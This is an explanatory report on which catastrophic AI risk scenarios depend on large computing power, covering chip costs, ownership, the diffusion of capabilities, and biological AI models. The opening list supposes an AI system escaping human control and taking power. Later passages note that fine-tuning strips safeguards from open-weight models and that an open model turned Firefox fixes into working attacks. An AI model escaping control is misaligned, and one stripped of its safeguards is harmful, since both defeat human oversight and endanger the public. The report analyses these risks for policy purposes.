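# Which catastrophic AI risk scenarios depend on access to large amounts of computing power

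## What does it mean for an AI catastrophe to depend on computing power?

Building a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A developer starts with a model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, runs it on large amounts of text and other data, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Using the finished model also takes arithmetic, though each answer takes far less than building the model did. Researchers call the computing power used to build or run AI "compute", and measure it either as operations performed or as chips available over time.

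Compute has a special place in arguments about catastrophic risk because it is physical. Ideas spread for nothing and a trained model copies like any other file, but chips come out of a small number of factories, draw a lot of electricity and sit in large buildings. If a feared catastrophe requires a huge stock of chips, only a few companies and governments could cause it, and anyone watching those few has some hope of preventing it. If a downloaded model and a desktop computer are enough, watching data centres does very little. People who argue about AI regulation often speak of AI risk as one thing, but the scenarios they have in mind may differ a good deal on this point:

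- A person or small group uses AI help to make and release a biological weapon.
- Criminals or states use AI to break into computer systems, defraud people or spread propaganda on a scale that no human workforce could manage.
- An AI system pursuing goals of its own escapes human control and takes power, which writers on the subject call an AI takeover.
- AI does the work of AI researchers, each generation of models builds a better one, and capabilities run ahead of anyone's ability to check them.
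- A small group seizes a state with the help of AI, or a government uses AI to make its rule permanent.
- People hand their economic, political and cultural roles to AI one at a time, until they no longer steer their own societies.
- Competition over AI, or military reliance on it, leads states into a major war.

### Units and kinds of compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. People often confuse it with FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP and the speed of a data centre in FLOP/s, so dividing the size by the speed gives the time the run takes.

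Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. Experimental compute is what researchers use to test ideas before and between the large training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that research took the larger share in 2024, with most of that going to experiments. By these estimates, the final training runs, which get nearly all the public attention, used a minority of the company's compute.

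Chips differ in speed, so comparing fleets requires a common measure. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's recent TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure is a little imprecise because an operation on low-precision numbers is less work than one on high-precision numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains.

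### Four ways to depend on compute

Compute may be necessary to create a dangerous capability. If no existing model can do the dangerous thing, somebody has to train one that can, and only developers with a great many chips can train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. But the person who causes the harm need not have trained the model. A developer may publish an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, or a thief may copy the parameters from a company's servers. After that, people can misuse the model without having the compute needed to train it. Better methods also lower the compute that a given capability requires, so this kind of dependence tends not to last.

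Running a single copy is a separate requirement, usually a much lower one, and it depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The model's parameters have to fit in fast memory close to the processor. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's capability index in May 2026, has about a trillion parameters. Epoch's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts their total size at 500 gigabytes when each takes up four bits. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, or about 186 gigabytes a chip, so three chips would hold the model, but an ordinary laptop would not. Someone who uses a hosted service such as ChatGPT needs no chips at all, because the company runs the model on its own. But the company can then refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

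Some harms require much more inference compute than others. A model that explains a dangerous procedure to someone only has to do so once. Staffing a government ministry, running thousands of break-ins at the same time or doing the work of a research laboratory would take many copies of an AI system, and they may have to run for months. Someone who steals or downloads a model still needs enough computing power to run all those copies.

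Finally, the harm may require more compute than somebody else has. In that case, no fixed number of chips is enough, because the total keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a company that bought nothing that year ended it with about a third of its earlier share. Defenders' compute matters as much as rivals'. An attacker with ten thousand copies of a skilled hacking model is in a much weaker position if defenders set a million copies looking for the same flaws a month earlier.

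A scenario can depend on computing power in some of these ways but not others, so each needs a separate answer. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train may run on three chips. A fleet of a million AI workers could overwhelm everybody if no one else had such a fleet, but it would be unremarkable if every large company had one.

### A worked example

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, which is also a size that some laws use as a threshold. Suppose that each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s. An H100 manages about that much in training, where communication and waiting take up more than half of its rated 16-bit speed. With 100,000 chips:

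100,000 × 4×10^14 FLOP/s = 4×10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ 4×10^19 FLOP/s = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The developer can now turn the same cluster over to running the finished model. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than a word. For every token, each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition, so a model needs about two FLOP per active parameter per token. (Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and those are the active ones.) With 100 billion active parameters, that comes to 2×10^11 FLOP per token:

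4×10^19 FLOP/s ÷ 2×10^11 FLOP per token = 2×10^8 tokens per second

If each copy generates 100 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person can type or read, 200 million tokens a second is enough for two million copies. A developer who can train a frontier model in a month therefore has a very large AI workforce as soon as training ends. A thief who steals the parameters gets the model but not the computing power to run that many copies, and this difference comes up in nearly every scenario.

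Two million is a ceiling, and real systems fall well short of it, largely because the processors spend so much time waiting for memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again, along with the cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack, reading 500 gigabytes of parameters at 576 terabytes a second takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the rack is writing for one user or for hundreds. Operators therefore batch many conversations so that they share each read of the parameters. Once one copy of a model is running, running a second or even a hundredth takes almost no extra chip time.

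This saving is limited because each conversation has its own cache. At around 8,500 tokens of text, each conversation adds about 265 megabytes of reading to every step. Long texts also require arithmetic that the rule of two FLOP per parameter leaves out, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the rack's output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous conversations when users send 8,000 tokens of input, and at about 130 when they send 25,000. Epoch then calibrated the calculation against 111 test runs of the preceding version of the model. In the best fit, the hardware reached 65 per cent of its rated arithmetic speed and only 30 per cent of its rated memory bandwidth, which lowered the estimate for short inputs to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

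Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that all of them together could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request carried 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, or roughly 5,900 per chip. With 128,000 tokens of input, as when an AI agent works through a large body of code, the total drops to 500 million, or about 145 per chip. At that rate, 100,000 Blackwell chips would support about 145,000 copies running at 100 tokens a second. This is far below two million, even though a Blackwell chip is considerably faster than an H100 and Kimi K2.6 has only about 32 billion active parameters, a third of the number in the worked example. An operator could support more copies by keeping each agent's cache between steps, which avoids rereading the whole input, but for agents on long tasks the two million should probably still shrink by a factor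 of ten or more.

An operator can also choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this choice, accounting for limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network between chips, and calculates the highest speed several popular models can reach at each cost per token. Speed matters when a plan's steps must be done in order, while the number of copies matters when the work can be split into independent parts. A count of FLOP does not capture these differences. It has also understated recent growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

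### Four scales of access

We can sort the people who might cause a catastrophe by the computing hardware they can get: one consumer device, a few server chips, thousands of chips, or 100,000 or more. The boundaries and prices are approximate.

The H100's release price of $34,000 is a fair guide to the cost of buying one server chip. Rental prices can be estimated from what the largest customers spend. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion. Its fleet grew that year from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so if the average was around a million, it paid roughly two dollars per H100-equivalent per hour. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and for part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. If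 the whole sum went on Colossus 1, the price would be just under six dollars an hour. The actual price must be lower, because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2. By the time of that deal, hourly prices across the industry had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026. The table uses a range of two to six dollars an hour and the figures from the worked example. Small customers do not get the same terms as OpenAI, so the rents in the upper rows are the least certain.

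| Scale of access | Buying the chips | Renting for 30 days | Time for a 10^26 FLOP training run | Ceiling on copies of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer device | Up to a few thousand dollars | Not needed | More than 8,000 years | Usually none, for lack of memory |
| Eight server chips | $272,000 | $12,000 to $35,000 | About 990 years | 160 |
| 5,000 chips | $170 million | $7 million to $22 million | About 19 months | 100,000 |
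| 100,000 chips | $3.4 billion | $145 million to $430 million | 29 days | 2 million |

Very many people own a consumer device that can run a small open-weight model, and they can do so without anyone's permission. A small company, a university group, a criminal gang or a well-off individual can rent a few server chips by the hour. These are far too few to train a frontier model from scratch, but they can hold the largest open-weight models and run dozens of copies, perhaps more. Moving from a laptop to a single server therefore increases the capacity to run models by more than the difference in price suggests.

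A large company, a well-funded start-up or almost any national government could afford thousands of chips. The 19 months in the table may be feasible for a patient group with a fixed target, but they are much too slow for anyone who needs to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

Very few actors could assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips. The purchase prices above cover only the chips, and servers, networking and buildings add substantially to them, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a cluster of this size needs about 200 megawatts. The frontier AI companies are already well past this scale. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities around it in the third quarter of 2026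 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Money is not always enough, since leaders at most of the big AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so these totals quickly go out of date.

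Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, while Google and Meta own large fleets but use much of them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's median estimates of what the leading developers were using in December 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million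 for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Scenarios that depend on having more compute than anyone else are less likely in one respect, because no developer was close to a majority, with OpenAI at perhaps 10 to 15 per cent. They are more likely in another, because a company or government with enough money or legal authority could redirect the large amount of compute outside the frontier laboratories.

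The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes for itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is widening, and the American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of them are slow models. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

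An older, lower estimate puts China's share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. It counts the chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 9 per cent, close to the newer figure. Chinese developers can use more compute than China holds because they can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which American export rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. Neither the ownership figure nor the smuggling estimate includes these rented chips.

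Production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designed over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Like Google, Amazon and AMD, it sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs that limit how many chips the industry can make: advanced logic (the processor itself), high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins the two. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon.

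China's main alternative is Huawei, which builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

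The narrow supply chain gives governments real leverage over anyone who wants to assemble a new cluster of 100,000 chips, but much less over someone who wants only eight of the roughly 20 million chips in the world. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers got enough chips past export controls to fill more than 80,000 eight-chip servers.

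## How soon can a capability that needed a large data centre run on ordinary hardware?

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling and chips keep getting cheaper, so a model that only a handful of companies can build today may be within reach of a university group some years from now. The diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to a less well-resourced group, is usually much shorter for people who can download a model somebody else has published than for people who have to train one themselves.

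### How capabilities get cheaper

Algorithmic progress means better methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers express it as a factor. If a new method needs 10^25 FLOP to produce a model as good as the old method produced with 10^26, the gain is tenfold. The name is a little misleading, because much of the gain probably comes from cleaner and better-chosen training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Such comparisons imply a two- to fivefold gain each year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

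Cheaper chips lower the cost of a computation without changing the number of operations it needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. That is slow compared with algorithmic progress, but the two gains multiply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost therefore fell nearly fourfold each year.

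In distillation, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes it, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability without the compute needed to train from scratch. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps developers catch up with a stronger model, but someone has to build that model first.

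Quantisation shrinks a finished model by storing each parameter less precisely, often in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run and largely determines what fits on a home computer. Epoch AI estimated what fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500 in 2025. A 4-bit parameter takes about 0.54 bytes in practice, so 40 billion of them fill roughly 22 gigabytes. The cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes another 7 gigabytes and other software about 2, so the card is almost full. Reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, the cache grows to about 16 gigabytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters.

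Once a trained model is released or stolen, others can use it without paying to train it, and this is hard to undo. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the parameters of the largest open-weight models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also points out that deleting a dangerous model may do little to reassure other governments, because its owner may be unable to prove to them that every copy is gone.

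Finally, a developer can spread a training run over many small clusters connected by ordinary networks. Barnett treats this as one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model out of sight of inspectors, though he gives no figures for how far the technique has advanced. Distributed training does not reduce the total compute needed. A run that would occupy 100,000 chips for a month in one building needs at least as many chip-hours when the chips are spread over a hundred buildings, and probably more, because slow connections leave chips idle. The technique is therefore most useful to a government or company that has many chips and wants to hide them, and of little use to someone who has only eight.

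### Who gains when compute goes further

Pilz, Heim and Brown built a simple model of what these improvements do to the distribution of AI capabilities. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, which depends on the price performance of hardware, *f_h*. The budget produces a model with performance *p*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

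Both functions improve over time, so on a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, the curve moves up and to the left. Any given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any given sum also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

The performance effect means that whatever lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets the largest developers build a better model than anyone has had before. If everyone has the same methods, the biggest spenders keep finding new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else gets them later.

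The biggest spenders do better in practice than in the simple model, because they keep some of their methods secret and their budgets grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the effective compute of the biggest spenders grows 15-fold a year, while that of a group with a fixed budget grows threefold.

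### From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP

Suppose that a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the size of run that took 100,000 chips 29 days in the earlier example. At the same speed per chip, eight server chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 36 days, for a rent of perhaps $15,000 to $40,000. The compute needed therefore has to fall by a factor of 10,000 before a small company or a criminal gang could train the model for itself. If it falls by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is:

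t = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(g)

The capability would reach ordinary hardware in 8.4 years if g = 3 and in 2.2 years if g = 60. Barnett gives these rates as the low and high ends of published estimates. Eight years is enough time to negotiate a treaty or rebuild a country's public health system, but two years probably isn't.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The study covers 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains in post-training, the later stages that turned language models into useful assistants and, more recently, into models that reason at length before answering.

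The figure of 60, the top of the published range, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher took models released between 2023 and 2025 and grouped them by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slopes of these lines ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times a year. Their weighted average is 57, which Scher rounds to 60, but their median is only 16. Scher's own overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

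Scher also differed from most earlier researchers in measuring catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute that followers need to match an existing model. The earlier work mostly measured progress at the frontier, which is how much better methods improve the best models when compute stays the same. Catch-up can be faster because followers can distil the leader's model and already know that the capability is possible. Catch-up is the right quantity to use for questions about diffusion.

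The rate of progress is also easy to overestimate. Some developers tune later models to do well on the benchmarks, and reasoning models reach high scores partly by doing more work each time they run, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. One commenter on Scher's post objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had used unusually large amounts of compute for their abilities, which made their successors look efficient. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16. Two Chinese models give some support to the faster rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, about seven and a half months after the older model's release. If that pace held, it would be about 40 times a year.

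In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. They fitted a statistical model to a broad capability index, excluding models known to be distilled, and their fit relies heavily on 12 models from Meta's Llama series. They also tried a direct method much like Scher's, which gave a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400, but they considered it less reliable. This method can give implausible rates when it compares models released close together. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that one-month difference to a year gives a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

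| What the estimate covers | Fall in training compute per year | Wait for a drop from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 8.4 years |
| Statistical fit to a capability index, distilled models left out | 6 times | 5.1 years |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, all stages of training | 10 times | 4.0 years |
| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025, median | 16 times | 3.3 years |
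| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025, weighted average | 60 times | 2.2 years |

The newsletter's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though its author says these numbers might change from day to day. For catch-up, around 10 or slightly higher seems reasonable. Even the commenter who criticised Scher's method thought 3 was too low, and predicted a fall of about 13 times over the following year for one level of capability.

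All these waits are based on the assumption that efficiency gains apply equally at every scale, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times. Most of it comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If this is right, much of the apparent progress from steady invention was the result of developers building bigger models, and anyone limited to a small scale would have gained far less. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the largest figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The results are still a reason to doubt that the trend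 among frontier models holds at the scale of eight rented chips.

### How long the lag is now

Open-weight models, which people can download, trail the best models by months. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 with the history of the best models of any kind, and found an average lag of four months. It used a lenient test, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. An earlier measurement, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

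These figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, against 4 to 6 on public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so a capability may exist for months before outsiders can start measuring the lag.

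Two government institutes have tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that its hacking skills lagged the frontier by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The latest figure, from October 2026, is 6 to 7 months for the successor model GLM-5.3, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The sources use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap in hacking ability is still narrowing. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight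 models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

The wait is somewhat longer for a model that has to run on a single consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models small enough for a top gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on a combined index in December 2024, and a Qwen model that fits on one card scored 53 less than eight months later. Small models are more likely to have been trained to do well on particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The measurement is also more than a year old.

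These lags depend on companies with large data centres publishing their models, so they don't show how long training takes to become cheap. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had in August 2025. Training it took an estimated 5.8×10^24 FLOP, which may be less than a tenth of what GPT-5 took, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Training Kimi K2.5 would still take about 57 years on eight server chips, or about a month on 5,000. The public got this capability within half a year because a company with thousands of chips trained a model and gave it away. If such companies stopped publishing their models, and nobody stole any, everyone else would again have to wait years for algorithmic progress.

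Companies that publish their models are catching up faster than their budgets would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If methods improve tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind, but the measured lags are mostly shorter. Distillation from the leaders' models probably explains part of the difference, and tuning for benchmarks may explain some of it. Leading developers also use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in spending may overstate the gap in training compute.

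### Are dangers that depend on compute temporary?

With lags this short, some harms that now require large amounts of compute will soon be possible with much less. If a model above a certain level of ability is dangerous in anybody's hands, only a few companies can cause the harm at first, but a growing number of people can later. Restrictions on large data centres can delay this kind of danger, but they become less useful each year as algorithms improve.

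The conclusion is much weaker where the danger comes from having more compute than others. If a leader has 100 times as much compute as a rival and both use the same methods, faster algorithmic progress leaves that ratio unchanged. It does help the rival reach the leader's present level sooner, in 1.1 years if methods become 60 times as efficient each year rather than 4.2 years if they become 3 times as efficient, but the leader will have advanced further by then. The same applies to the number of copies each can run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so running a million copies of today's best model will soon cost everyone much less.

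Pilz and colleagues identify conditions under which a lead matters more or less. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them very little since, so small developers have caught up. In direct contests, such as financial trading, a slightly better model may win nearly everything. A leader may also use a brief lead to gain lasting advantages, such as a large base of users. Whether the danger from a lead is temporary therefore depends on what someone can do with it in a few months or a year. If they can disarm their rivals or take over a government, it makes little difference that the rivals would have had the same model within a year.

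### What defenders can do in the meantime

The lag gives defenders a period with better models than most attackers have. Pilz and colleagues propose that the largest developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, tell governments what they find, and use the models to build defences before weaker versions spread. In computer security, building defences means finding and repairing flaws. A developer can lengthen that period by giving defenders a model months before its general release.

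Four to seven months is long enough to repair a known flaw in a popular program, but not to replace the old equipment in a hospital or a power station. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Defenders therefore have to deliver repairs quickly as well as find the flaws.

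Governments could also try to lengthen the lag. Barnett suggests restricting research that makes training more efficient or easier to distribute, and limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. He thinks preventing the training of a dangerous model would take far fewer resources than containing one that exists, because containment would mean watching every small cluster able to run it. AISI notes that once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

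All of this works best where a better model helps the defender at least as much as a slightly older one helps the attacker. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is true in every field, and give biotechnology as an example of one that may greatly favour the attacker.

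## Does help from AI with biological weapons depend on large computing power?

Two kinds of AI system could help someone make a biological weapon. A general-purpose language model such as Claude or ChatGPT can explain concepts, plan experiments and suggest why one failed. A biological design model, trained on DNA, proteins or similar data, predicts what a given sequence will do or proposes new ones. Scientists use both for ordinary research, so a ban on either would hinder that work.

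### What the models take to build and run

The best general models take around 10^26 FLOP to train. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 took only about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, and a few server chips can run a model of its size.

Biological AI models take much less computing power to train than frontier models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and the known training runs range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The smallest would take a few minutes on one H100 GPU. The largest use about a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier run and cost in the high millions of dollars. Universities build most of these models, though companies have a larger share of the prominent ones.

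Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, is among the largest, with 40 billion parameters. *NABench* (2025) puts the data behind the Evo 2 family at 8.8 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as running a model, because the software must also work out how to adjust each parameter. One pass through the data would therefore take:

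6 × (4×10^10 parameters) × (8.8×10^12 tokens) ≈ 2×10^24 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 chips would finish training the model in about 12 days and eight chips in about 21 years. Running the model takes far less hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 80 gigabytes and fits on one recent server chip, and a version with 7 billion parameters fits on a gaming card. Long inputs need more memory. Many genomics groups can use such models only on short stretches of DNA, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025).

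Training compute is also growing more slowly for biology models than for general ones. Epoch AI found that it has grown about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models since 2021 and about 2.2-fold a year for specialised models such as AlphaFold since 2022, compared with fivefold a year for the largest general models. This may be partly because extra compute improves biology models less. Epoch AI considers the quantity and quality of biological data a tighter limit than compute, and suspects that compute matters even less for the abilities most open to misuse.

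### Whether safeguards survive release

A company that hosts a general model can use separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous conversations. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because skilled people can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Hosting also lets a company see who is asking. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Those it caught included state-backed research groups, according to Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026).

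These protections can be removed once a model's parameters are published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, has already stripped the safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. Fine-tuning is also cheap. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security put the cost of modifying a leading model at a few hundred dollars, at a time when training one cost tens of millions (CNAS, 2023).

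Most biological models have no safeguards to remove. They take in sequences, which don't show what the user intends, so they cannot refuse a request. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of the other models in its database. The developers of Evo 2 left certain viral sequences out of its training data. This makes the published model less dangerous, but someone with its parameters and the missing data can train the ability back in.

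### The 10^23 FLOP threshold

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models in general and 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers of biological models above the lower threshold had to tell the federal government about their cybersecurity, their red-teaming (attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour before release) and their other precautions, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

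A single threshold of 10^26 training operations would have missed biological models. Even Evo 2, which came later, used only about a fiftieth of that amount. The worry was that a specialised model could be dangerous even if it was small. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that people could use design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to get dangerous sequences past screening.

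A university could afford a run of 10^23 FLOP, which would take a hundred chips 29 days and cost roughly $140,000 to $430,000 in rent. But the threshold would have been easy to avoid, because a model trained mostly on text, with a large minority of biological data, fell under the higher limit. Developers could also have adapted an existing model, which usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of this kind. If data matters more than compute, the threshold was also a poor guide to danger, because two models of the same size may differ greatly depending on whether their training data included viruses that infect people.

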